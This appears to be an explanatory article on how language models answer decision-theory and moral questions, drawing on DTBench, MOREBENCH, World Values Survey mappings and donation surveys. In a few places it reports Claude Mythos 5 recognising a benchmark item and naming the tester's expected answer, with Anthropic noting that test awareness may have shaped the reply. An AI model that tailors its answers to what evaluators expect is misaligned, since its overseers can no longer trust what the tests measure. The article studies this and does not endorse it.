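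The question did not state the predictor's accuracy, so the models that switched may have assumed a different accuracy from those that did not. A better test would offer the $1,001 prize twice, first with a 99 per cent accurate predictor and then with a 99.99 per cent accurate one. A model that follows EDT or FDT should take both boxes in the first case and one in the second. A model that follows CDT should take both boxes each time, and one that has only learned to say "one box" should say it each time.

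### How DTBench works

DTBench, created by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, uses many more problems. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of its 537 questions. According to Cooper and colleagues, Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently validated all 407 capability questions. The capability questions concern cases in which someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour or the model interacts with near-copies of itself.

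A model's capability score is the percentage of the 407 questions it answers correctly. Epoch AI reports that random guessing would score 40 per cent, and that the benchmark's creators believe a perfect reasoner would score 100 or very close to it. Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent, getting about eight questions wrong, so the test has little room left to distinguish between the strongest models.

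Each answer to the 130 attitude questions can match the recommendation of EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. The attitude score is the percentage of answers that match EDT. Epoch AI takes its results from the public Conceptual Reasoning Index leaderboard, so they reflect each model's highest reasoning effort.

Some attitude questions are poor measures of which decision theory a model favours. In an example from Cooper, Alice is programming an AI agent with the help of an AI assistant, which notices that her program will make the agent behave more like CDT than EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" in all four runs. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could reject CDT and still think the assistant has no duty to warn her. Cooper calls such questions "confounded" and thinks Anthropic probably included them in its published charts, which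 would make its models look less favourable to EDT than they are.

### The trend with capability

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that scored higher on the capability questions also gave more EDT answers to the attitude questions. So did models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on user votes. The DTBench study later repeated the comparison with newer models, correlating how often they reject CDT answers with their DTBench capability scores, their release dates, and their scores on TextArena, a more general measure of ability.

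| Models | DTBench capability | TextArena | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models) |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All developers | 0.80 | – | – |
| All except Anthropic | 0.78 | – | – |

In a straight-line fit, capability accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation in attitude among Anthropic's models and about 30 per cent among OpenAI's. These percentages are the squares of the correlations. Leaving out Anthropic's models hardly changes the overall figure, so the trend does not depend on them.

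The overall correlation is higher than OpenAI's own, possibly because the larger group covers a wider range of ability, which can make a trend easier to see. Chance could also play a part. If each company's figure came from a dozen models, for example, the 95 per cent interval would run from about zero to 0.85 for OpenAI's 0.55, and from about 0.89 to 0.99 for Anthropic's 0.97. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the companies would probably be real, although the true intervals are wider because models from one company are not independent.

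Release date predicts the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models as well as capability does, so comparing the models cannot show which of the two matters. Varying one model's reasoning effort avoids this problem because the training data stays the same. Anthropic did this for the system card of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published with the models in June 2026, and found that both capability scores and agreement with evidential decision theory rose with effort. A similar comparison in DTBench was noisy because recent models do not improve much on the capability questions at higher effort. Anthropic's result is more informative, but it covers only one company's models, and extra effort also gives a model more time to work out which answer the tester expects.

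These figures are good evidence of a trend with capability, and the trend persists after researchers control for how well each model understands each scenario. They are weaker evidence of convergence, because parallel trends at two companies could produce the same correlations. However, the overall correlation of 0.80 leaves only about 36 per cent of the variation for everything except capability, including differences between developers.

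The trend goes against a prediction by Alex Mallen, cited in the system card, that models trained to seek reward will probably act according to CDT. He bases this on how many reinforcement learning methods work, which is by strengthening whichever actions cause a model to receive a high reward. Training Kimi K2.6 to play twin prisoner's dilemmas did make it more sympathetic to CDT, but if ordinary training has the same effect, some other influence has outweighed it so far.

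### Whether the answers fit one theory

DTBench's attitude score measures agreement with EDT, but a model that follows FDT could also score high, because the two theories recommend the same answer on nearly all of the benchmark's questions. A tester can distinguish them by finding several problems on which they differ and checking whether the model's answers follow one theory's pattern.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Models' answers |
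|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, $1,000,000 prize | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box from all nine models in 2025 and all seven in early 2026 |
| Newcomb's problem, $1,001 prize | Both boxes | One box only if p is above 0.9995 | One box only if p is above 0.9995 | Two models switched to both boxes |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Disputed | Smoke | Smoke, from all six models that answered |
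| XOR blackmail | Refuse to pay | Pay | Refuse to pay | Claude Mythos 5 refused in a published transcript |

In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. All six models that answered it in the early 2026 test chose to smoke, five with high confidence and Kimi K2.5 with low confidence. FDT recommends smoking and taking one box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed FDT with Nate Soares, suggests looking for this pattern, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The pattern does not rule out EDT, because many of EDT's defenders argue that EDT also recommends smoking. The DTBench team considers that argument at least reasonable. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the team said that the benchmark contains very few problems like the smoking lesion and does not assume that EDT recommends against smoking.

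XOR blackmail separates the theories more clearly. A perfect predictor knows whether a scandal that would cost someone $150 million is coming. It sends that person a letter only if there is no scandal and they will pay $100 million on receiving the letter, or there is a scandal and they will refuse. Recipients who pay have no scandal and lose $100 million, while those who refuse have one and lose $150 million, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying cannot prevent the scandal.

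FDT compares the policy of paying with the policy of refusing. Let s be the probability of a scandal. A person who would pay receives the letter only when there is no scandal, so their average loss in millions of dollars is 100(1 − s) + 150s. A person who would refuse receives it only when there is a scandal, so their average loss is 150s. Refusing therefore loses 100(1 − s) million dollars less on average, which is $99 million if s is 1 per cent.

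#### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7

The published transcript in which Mythos 5 refused to pay comes from Anthropic's system card. At the highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions, and in 102 of them it worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. FDT therefore fits 100 of the 102 choices, EDT fits 92 and CDT fits 10. If Mythos 5 had chosen at random in the 12 cases, the chance of it following FDT in 10 or more would have been about 2 per cent.

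Anthropic concludes that the trend may be better described as one toward FDT. One weakness in the evidence is that Mythos 5 itself decided what FDT recommended, and no expert has labelled the questions to check its judgments. Another is that it could recognise some of the questions. In the XOR blackmail transcript, it identified the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that discusses the problem, recalled that they favour refusing, and called "no" the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected that reply.

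*Opus 4.7 Part 1* had already argued that stronger models were moving toward a pattern that a test of EDT against CDT could not capture, and reported that Opus 4.7 denied endorsing EDT when asked directly. If a preference for FDT explains this pattern, Opus 4.7 should depart from EDT mainly where FDT does. After excluding confounded questions, Cooper found 17 on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT cannot explain those departures. The two theories clearly differ on only three, one of which mentions EDT by name, and the remaining question is unclear. Most of Opus 4.7's departures therefore look like leanings toward CDT, or mistakes.

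One of the 13 problems is a disguised version of the smoking lesion. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of giving up smoking, which FDT and many of EDT's defenders reject. In early 2026, when the tester named the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to smoke. These are different models, but this contrast would be expected if Claude had learned the usual answer to a famous problem without learning to apply the reasoning elsewhere. Giving the same model both versions of each problem would test this directly.

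#### Updateless reasoning

Part of the disagreement over EDT and FDT is about whether to reconsider a choice after learning new facts. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a stranded traveller and offers him a lift only if she predicts that he will pay her on reaching town. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so both CDT and ordinary EDT recommend keeping the money. A traveller who reasons this way gets no lift. FDT recommends paying, and so does an updateless version of EDT, which follows the policy that would have been best before the traveller learned where he was.

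DTBench has only a few questions that test updateless reasoning, including XOR blackmail. Its creators tentatively plan to add more, so that they can score updateless reasoning separately from the choice between EDT and CDT. They are less likely to add a test that distinguishes updateless EDT from FDT, because cases where everyone agrees that the two differ are hard to find. One member of the team knows of no case where they clearly differ. If there are none, a model that prefers FDT to updateless EDT may only be choosing between two names for the same theory.

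When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each named functional decision theory in all 100 runs, so the true rate of other answers is probably below 4 per cent for each model. Fable 5 often added that it favoured the wider family of theories popular on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Kimi K2.6 sometimes chose causal decision theory instead.

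Fable 5's answers do not all fit a preference for functional decision theory (FDT). It took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under PhilBench's default wording, although FDT recommends taking one. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, consistently followed FDT across a hundred problems in DTBench. Yet the wording of a single prompt was enough to produce the opposite answer on Newcomb's problem.

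#### Sleeping Beauty

All seven models in the early 2026 test gave the thirder answer, which usually rests on a count of wakings. In 100 repetitions, about 50 tosses land heads and produce one waking each, and about 50 land tails and produce two each, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. Halfers reply that Beauty knew in advance that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change her 50% confidence that the coin landed heads.

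The tester suggested that thirders tend to favour EDT or FDT, and halfers CDT. But a thirder who follows simple EDT can accept a bet that loses money on average. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can accept a bet that wins $10 if the coin landed tails and loses $30 if it landed heads. Under EDT, accepting now is evidence that she also accepts at the other waking, so she expects to win $20 in total if the coin landed tails. With a confidence of two thirds in tails, she values the bet at 2/3 × $20 − 1/3 × $30, or about $3.33, and accepts. Before the experiment, when the probability of tails is one half, the same policy is worth 1/2 × $20 − 1/2 × $30, or −$5.

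A thirder who follows CDT avoids the loss by refusing the bet. She counts only the $10 from the present bet, so she values it at 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $30, or about −$3.33. A halfer who follows EDT values the bet at −$5 and also refuses. Anyone who chooses the best policy before the experiment and sticks to it, as FDT's supporters recommend, refuses too, whatever her confidence in heads on waking.

The models' combination of one-boxing and the thirder answer therefore makes sense if they reason about policies, but not if they follow simple EDT. The tester asked only for positions and confidence levels, so the results don't show whether these models would take the bet. Offering it to them would show more about their decision theory than asking for another confidence level. The models were generally more confident about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem, and the tester suspected that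 people would be the opposite.

### How people answer

In 2020, 39 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. Both boxes also led in 2009, by about 31 to 21 per cent, with 47 per cent giving some other response. Specialists in decision theory are much further from the models, with 73 per cent favouring both boxes in 2020 and about a fifth favouring one. There were 48 specialist respondents, so the margin of error on the 73 per cent is about 13 points, which is too small to explain the difference from philosophers in general.

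The general public seems to be more evenly divided. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem to the academic literature in 1969, reported that almost all the friends and students he asked were sure of their answer, but that they split nearly evenly between one box and two. Oesterheld reviewed later surveys and found that respondents in the larger ones also split almost evenly, with slightly more choosing one box.

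LessWrong users' answers are closest to the models', though less uniform than a model's would be if it always took one box. In the forum's 2013 survey, 63 per cent chose one box and 7 per cent chose both boxes, according to *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*. No later survey of that community seems to have included the question.

As models improve, they tend to move away from the answer that most specialists give. One explanation is that the models are right, and that specialists may be reluctant to abandon CDT over one strange example because they learned it as the standard account of rational choice. The strongest models' capability scores show that they understand CDT almost perfectly, so they are not rejecting it through ignorance. Newcomb-like problems are also less strange for an AI model than for a person, because developers can copy a model, run it again on the same input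 and predict much of what it will do. A theory that handles predictors badly is therefore a worse guide for a model than for a person.

Secret doubt about the predictor is a poor explanation for why specialists take both boxes, though one-boxers sometimes offer it. Nozick's argument for taking both boxes grants that the predictor is excellent, and many people who accept the argument would gladly commit to one box before the prediction, since the commitment would then affect what is predicted. Specialists do not reject the idea that human choices are predictable either. Only about 4 per cent of decision theorists in the 2020 survey accepted libertarian free will, the view most likely to make someone think that a reliable predictor is impossible.

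The other explanation is that stronger models have better absorbed the views of the people who write most about the problem online. Several replies in the 2025 test called the predictor "Omega" and discussed the problem in terms of "CDT" and "EDT", as LessWrong users usually do. One-boxing is also easier to defend in a sentence, because one-boxers end up rich. On this view, specialists have considered that argument and rejected it, while stronger models have become better at repeating it. Fable 5's two-boxing under PhilBench's default wording is harder to explain this way.

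DTBench gives some evidence that models aren't simply repeating answers from old forum debates, because most of its questions are original. But a model could have learned a forum's favourite theory from those debates and applied it correctly to new cases. High capability scores also don't show that the models' choices are wise. Specialists in decision theory know what each theory recommends too, yet they are more likely than other philosophers to take both boxes, while higher-scoring models are more likely to take one.

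## Metaethical and moral questions

DTBench put the same decision problems to weak and strong models, so researchers could see attitudes shift as capability rose. The evidence on metaethics is much more limited, consisting mostly of single votes on differently worded questions, and the testers did not put the same wording to weaker and stronger models. Researchers have studied practical moral questions far more, including with a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas and a comparison of 25 models with people in about 100 countries.

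### Whether there are moral facts

In January 2025, all five models in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* accepted moral realism, and the four American ones also accepted cognitivism about moral judgements. Most philosophers accept both positions.

Later votes have split. The software company Opper runs an online "roundtable" in which several models discuss a question with one another and then vote. In *Is ethics objective?*, Claude Opus 4.8 voted yes and the other four models voted no. In *What is the nature of morality?*, three of six models, including GPT-5, voted that morality is subjective. *Which of the following meta-ethical positions is strongest?* produced three votes for constructivism, one for expressivism and two for naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what makes lives go well.

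| Question | Models | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism? (January 2025) | 5 | All moral realism |
| Is ethics objective? | 5 | 4 no, 1 yes |
| What is the nature of morality? | 6 | 3 subjective, 3 other answers |
| Which metaethical position is strongest? | 6 | 3 constructivism, 2 naturalist realism, 1 expressivism |

At face value, the models went from more realist than philosophers to less realist. But the wording changed along with the models, and "objective" has several meanings. A constructivist who thinks every rational person must accept the same moral principles could call ethics objective because it has correct answers, or deny that it is objective because those answers depend on rational agents.

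Two plainer questions would separate most of the positions: can moral judgements be true, and does their truth depend on what people think or would agree to? Expressivists have traditionally denied that moral judgements can be true in the ordinary sense. Realists and constructivists think they can be true, but disagree about whether people's attitudes or reasoning make them true. Moral relativists hold that a moral claim can be true for one culture or person and false for another. A model that votes "subjective" could be an expressivist or a relativist, so the votes do not show how many models accept relativism.

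The models used familiar philosophical arguments. GPT-5 argued that agreement between cultures is no evidence of moral facts, because groups that forbid murder and theft tend to survive whether or not such facts exist. DeepSeek V4 Pro argued that nobody can verify moral claims the way people verify claims about the physical world. On the other side, in a separate Opper debate, Claude Opus 4.6 voted that moral facts are objective features of reality. It described the abolition of slavery as the correction of a mistake, and argued that a mistake is possible only if there is something to be wrong about. Another model in that debate made the usual objection that relativism cannot distinguish being mistaken from being different.

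Much depends on whether anti-realists can explain moral progress. Simple subjectivists, who think morality is only opinion, will find it hard to say why the abolition of slavery was an improvement and not just a change. Constructivists can more easily reply that slaveholders broke principles they already applied to one another, so the argument from progress is weaker against them. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which voted for naturalist realism, instead objected that a procedure of reasoning meant to create binding rules may have to assume some of those rules at the start, and that constructivism becomes relativism if people may use different procedures.

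These votes are weak evidence of any model's settled position. Each result comes from one session, and the votes are not independent, because the models read one another's arguments before the final vote. The site also calls three votes out of six a "majority." GPT-5 defended moral realism in the exchange that a reader of *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* described, but it voted "subjective" at the roundtable.

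The stated positions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do not change steadily with capability. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave no clear answer on moral realism in December 2022, GPT-4o accepted realism in January 2025, and GPT-5 later voted that ethics is subjective. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted realism, Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism in the reader's anecdote, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 voted that ethics is objective. DeepSeek-R1 accepted realism, while the later DeepSeek V4 Pro voted that ethics is not objective. Because the wording of the question changed nearly every time, these results do not show whether the answers differed because of the models or the wording.

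### Skill in moral reasoning

Models also named different ethical theories in January 2025, from virtue ethics to consequentialism. *MOREBENCH* (2025), published that October, tests how well models reason about moral problems, whichever theory they favour. It contains 1,000 scenarios in which a model either advises a person or acts on its own. In one, a person wonders whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

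Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning would include or avoid, and is weighted from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit. Reasoning earns credit for the merits it has and the faults it avoids. Suppose a scenario had only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −2. Reasoning that had the first merit, lacked the second and avoided the fault would earn 5 of 7 points, or 71 per cent.

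The language model GPT-oss-120b judges which criteria each piece of reasoning meets. It scored at least 76 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, when compared with human experts' labels. The experts agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.75).

The criteria do not reward a particular verdict. For 30 of the dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for one conclusion and another group did the same for the alternative. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance easily explains. The benchmark measures a skill, as DTBench's capability questions do. Two models could therefore score equally well and disagree about what to do in every dilemma, so similar high scores would not show that models agree about morality.

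#### Whether stronger models reason better

The researchers ran 14 models on 500 of the scenarios and graded the reasoning that each model wrote before its final answer. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five families that had more than one size. The smallest scored highest in the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families. Scores also had little relation to results on four other benchmarks, including AIME (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming), with correlations from −0.245 to 0.216.

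The result for size depends partly on how much the models write. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and the researchers think that small models need to spell out steps that large ones can take without writing them down. They therefore calculated a second score, which divides a model's average score by the average length of its reasoning in thousands of characters. On this score, the largest model came first in every family except Gemini 2.5. The corrected scores still had no clear connection with performance in mathematics or code.

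With so few models, there could still be a real connection. If the calculation included all 14, the 95 per cent interval around the correlation of 0.216 runs from about −0.36 to 0.67. The comparison is also uneven, because developers of closed models usually release only a summary of the reasoning, while open models show all of it. A summary would probably meet fewer of the benchmark's criteria than equally good reasoning shown in full. The two Qwen3 models, which are open, scored highest on three of the five aspects of reasoning that the benchmark grades. The researchers acknowledge that summaries and full reasoning are not strictly comparable, and this difference could hide a benefit of capability in the strongest closed models.

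Models did best at avoiding illegal or harmful recommendations, meeting 81.1 per cent of the criteria on average, and worst at explaining how conflicting considerations weigh against each other, at 47.9 per cent. (These averages are calculated from the paper's figures for individual models; its text gives lower ones.) The gaps between developers were much larger than the gaps between model sizes. On weighing considerations, the three Gemini models met between 26.9 and 33.2 per cent of the criteria, and the two Qwen3 models about 65 per cent. The Claude models did badly on helpfulness because they often proposed a "nuanced compromise" in their reasoning without concrete steps, an answer that a survey of positions would have to count as a hedge.

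The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in 2025. The models of late 2026 may not follow the same pattern, because more capable models may have closed some of the gaps or opened new ones.

#### Reasoning within a named theory

A companion set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five ethical theories, tests whether models can reason within a given theory. Models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian deontology, which forbids treating people merely as means, and 64.8 per cent on Benthamite act utilitarianism, on which people should choose whatever act produces the most pleasure and least pain. They averaged 58.0 per cent on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 per cent on Gauthierian contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. The fifth theory was Scanlonian contractualism, on which an act is wrong if every set of principles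 that allows it could reasonably be rejected by someone.

*MOREBENCH* calls this "partiality" toward Kant and Bentham, but the result doesn't show that the models hold those views, because the prompts told them which theory to use. A model can apply one theory better than another without preferring it. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own view in January 2025, both chose virtue ethics, one of the theories on which the later models scored lower. The scores may also differ because the criteria for some theories are easier to meet. Contractarian reasoning, for example, requires working out what each party could gain or lose from a bargain, and a model can leave out one of the parties.

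The differences between models were larger than the differences between theories. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 per cent, while the top model scored 74.7 per cent. A user who asks a chatbot to reason like an Aristotelian may therefore get a much better attempt from one company's model than from another's.

### Values on an international survey

The World Values Survey has asked people in about 100 countries about their beliefs since 1981. One of its statements is that men have more right to a job than women when work is scarce. In June 2026 The Economist gave the questionnaire to 25 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and placed them on a two-axis map that researchers usually use for countries. One axis runs from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression, which includes tolerance of minorities. The other runs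 from traditional religious and family values to secular ones.

Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) places every model except one in the self-expression half of a map of cultural values. Models were often more secular, and more sympathetic to environmental causes and civil rights, than the average respondent in any country. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, which learned only from texts published before 1931, but even it was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. These results fit Ali, Shah and Meghani's (2025) account of earlier research, which describes a consistent liberal orientation in most commercial models' ethical and political answers.

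Yet the investor Tunguz was surprised by how far apart the models were on the same map. GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, was close to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's own R1 and V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the range between traditional and secular values. Grok was apart from the others and more traditional. On this reading, knowing which company made a model does not reliably predict its values.

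Both descriptions can be right. Compared with the world's population, the models lean in the same direction, but they differ from one another in how far they lean. The shared direction matters most for whether chatbots reflect the values of Latin American or African countries. The spread among the models matters for whether they have converged, and it is wide enough to count against a claim that they already agree.

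The evidence that company of origin matters little is weaker than it looks. Twenty-five models make 300 pairs, and among that many, some pairs from different companies will be close and some from the same company will be far apart. A proper test would compare the average distance between models from the same company with the average distance between models from different companies, but neither account of the map gives those figures. The map also hides some disagreement because each axis combines the answers to several questions. Two models could appear close together even though one is more liberal about divorce and the other about abortion.

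The map also does not show whether the differences shrink as models become more capable. It includes models of different ages and strengths, but neither account orders them by test scores. The two models furthest toward self-expression are both small, fast versions of their companies' models.

#### Country and language

Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots* describes a study of chatbots as they were in February 2025, which found that their values differed partly along national lines. Mistral, which is French, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, put a lot of weight on following rules, whereas several other chatbots gave more weight to independence of thought and action. One of the researchers suggested that culture might play a part, since neither company is American. But Claude, which is American, was also in the rule-following group, and the researcher warned that the team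 had not repeated the study with newer models.

Comparisons of models from different countries can also confuse a model's origin with the language of the questions. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 items from the World Values Survey to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each query. The answers differed a lot and clustered by language more than by model. An American and a Chinese model answering in English will therefore tend to resemble each other more than either resembles itself answering in Chinese.

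A tester who questioned Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English would therefore see differences between countries that were largely due to language. Agreement in English is also limited evidence of convergence, because five models that give the same answer in English may change their answers in another language.

### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that models' preferences became more alike as their exam scores rose, a pattern they called "utility convergence." This finding comes closest to showing that models' values converge as models improve. However, stronger models are also more consistent, which could explain part of the increased similarity, and a model's preferences can change with the setting in which it is deployed.

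Comparing the claim with The Economist's scattered map raises a further difficulty. A long list of outcomes will include many on which nearly everyone agrees, and these can dominate a correlation. Suppose two models have preferences over 500 outcomes. They agree exactly on 400 of them, such as recovering from an illness or losing a home, but their preferences on the other 100, which are morally contested, are uncorrelated. Suppose also that the average preference is the same in both groups, and that preferences on the 400 have four times the variance of those on the 100. The overall correlation between the models is then (400 × 4) / (400 × 4 + 100 × 1), or about 0.94. That figure would suggest near-complete agreement, even though the models' preferences on the contested outcomes are unrelated.

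For this reason, a study of convergence should report the correlation separately for contested outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues' result may well hold for those outcomes too, and a rising correlation there would be much better evidence that models' moral preferences are converging.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses similar forced choices with newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model makes thousands of choices between two people, two companies or two countries, and the results form a ranking. The Center reports that the models clearly favour and trust some people and organisations more than others, but this could be true even if all the models had the same favourites. Using the rankings as evidence about convergence would require comparing them across models and checking how firmly each model holds its choices.

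### Money and careers

In May 2026, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum put two questions to seven models, some of them at more than one reasoning level, making ten configurations. One question asked where the model would give some money. The other asked for the best jobs "morally speaking" and told the model to use its best judgement to pick an answer, even though people disagree. Without that instruction, the models had typically answered the job question with generalities.

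The replies to the money question agreed most about global health. Eight of the ten put it first, one put it second, and Grok 4.1 put it fourth. On careers, seven replies put work on catastrophic risks from AI first or second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 did not mention it. Seven replies also listed "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), but none ranked it above fourth. The author graded each reply from 0 to 3 by how openly it relied on effective altruism. The average was 1.4 for money and 1.9 for careers.

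Other forum members looked for the cause of the agreement. One was worried that Claude could see a user's custom instructions even in a private chat, so he asked these models and a few others the money question through a service that bypasses those settings, and got the same pattern. Another got similar, perhaps slightly less extreme, answers from the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen and Kimi. A third asked ChatGPT and Gemini in French and Spanish and noticed little difference from English, although he was surprised by how much the answers varied between attempts.

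The results show this variation. GPT-5.5 ranked animal welfare second among the causes it would support at one reasoning setting, and left animals out at another. Across its three settings, Gemini 3 scored 0, 0 and 3 on money and 3, 3 and 2 on jobs, so neither score rose or fell steadily. Newer models did not always score higher either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored one point more than Opus 4.6 on both questions, while GPT-5.5 scored two points more than GPT-5.4 on money and one point less on jobs, at the same setting. With only one reply to each question, differences of this size could be due to chance.

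The models agreed less when the question sounded less like an invitation to compare causes. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, wrote her own version of the money question. Claude's answer to her scored 2, ChatGPT's scored 1 and Gemini's scored 0. Another member told Gemini that a trip to hospital with a son had made them feel privileged, and asked whether they could do anything to help. He tried this a couple of times and found no trace of effective altruism in the answers. When users asked Claude and ChatGPT about religious giving, the models devoted most of their answers to family and community and suggested setting aside a portion for effective charities abroad, which ChatGPT put at 10 to 20 per cent.

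Together, these tests suggest that the models share a default answer to an open question about giving, and that context easily changes it. The forum's members disagreed about why. One guessed that effective altruists write much of the good material on where to give when no cause is specified. If so, the models may be giving the most common answer.

The models' shared values may not extend consistently to animals. Freeborn's models favoured vegetarian or vegan diets in the survey that Northeastern University describes, and he wondered whether AI systems might be showing solidarity with other non-human agents. But only three of the ten replies about money included animal welfare. When another forum member asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek how they would distribute a million dollars, none allocated anything to animals. A model may thus favour animals when asked what to eat but leave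 them out when asked what to fund, so a tester who asked only one of these questions would misjudge how much the models care about animals.

### Clear cases and conflicts

Models agree more on easy moral questions than on hard ones. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) separates scenarios into clear and ambiguous cases. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the common-sense option. In ambiguous cases, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models were uncertain, meaning their answers were spread across the options, but a few large proprietary models shared a set of clear preferences.

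The models that agreed were among the largest of their day, which hints at a trend. This fits the idea that capability makes models more decisive and that they then make the same decisions. But large proprietary models also go through more post-training than most small ones, so the study cannot show whether size produced the shared preferences.

The five models from January 2025 agreed on some verdicts despite stating different moral theories. All of them would divert the trolley. When the only way to save the five people in the trolley's path was to push a man off a footbridge in front of it, GPT-4o would push him, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1 refused. Their stated theories do not predict this split. GPT-4o had chosen virtue ethics but justified pushing by the need to minimise harm, a consequentialist reason. Grok-2, the only model to choose consequentialism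 outright, refused, saying that ethical intuition often opposes actively harming one person to save others.

Differences between companies become much sharper when a user asks for something that breaks a rule. In the workplace benchmark that The Decoder describes, Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onward were the most deontological. They would refuse a whole task rather than break a norm, and they differed most from other companies' models on honesty. This fits the document on Claude's principles, in which Anthropic asks for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones. Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused, with little moral reflection.

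In the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT models are harder to place on a scale from rule-based to outcome-based ethics. Gemini was the easiest to steer, so its position depends more than the others' on the task's instructions. The GPT models tended to avoid moral language. If a GPT model and Claude both refuse a request, a test that records only the refusal will count them as agreeing, even though one may have given a moral reason and the other a practical one.

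Agreement is therefore strongest where one consideration clearly outweighs the others, as with the pedestrian or the diverted trolley. It is also strong where the model can answer as an impartial adviser, as in the bare question about giving money. It weakens when two principles conflict and the model has to give one up, most plainly in Claude's refusals and Grok's compliance. Models' answers on whether there are moral facts have changed with the wording, and sometimes within a single model, so they establish neither agreement nor disagreement. The only evidence that differences narrow with capability is the shared preferences of a few large models in 2024 and Mazeika and colleagues' rankings, and greater consistency could explain part of both.

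## Tracing agreement to its cause

Models from different companies could give the same answers because the answers are true. They could also agree because they learned from similar text, learned from one another, went through similar post-training, defer to the same authorities, or picked up the same side effects from reinforcement learning. These causes overlap, since post-training often includes reinforcement learning and sometimes uses text that other models wrote. Each should still produce a different pattern of agreement. Researchers have tested for some of these patterns, mostly on politics and everyday values and rarely on philosophy.

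### Shared mistakes and similar writing

Truth cannot explain why two models choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random picks.

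Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options attract anyone who makes a common mistake. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On HELM, two models from the same company matched on their mistakes about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. On the other leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and higher accuracy about 5. More accurate models therefore share more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them.

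Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to philosophy because it calls for judgement. They subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating and found that the differences correlated strongly, at about 0.65 for average models from different companies. The method inflates that figure because an unusual human rating moves both models' differences in the same direction, so they would correlate somewhat even if the models' ratings were unrelated.

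Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and they looked briefly for the reason. Harder questions made little difference. The trend was stronger in post-trained models, which suggests that post-training may contribute, but the researchers left the cause open.

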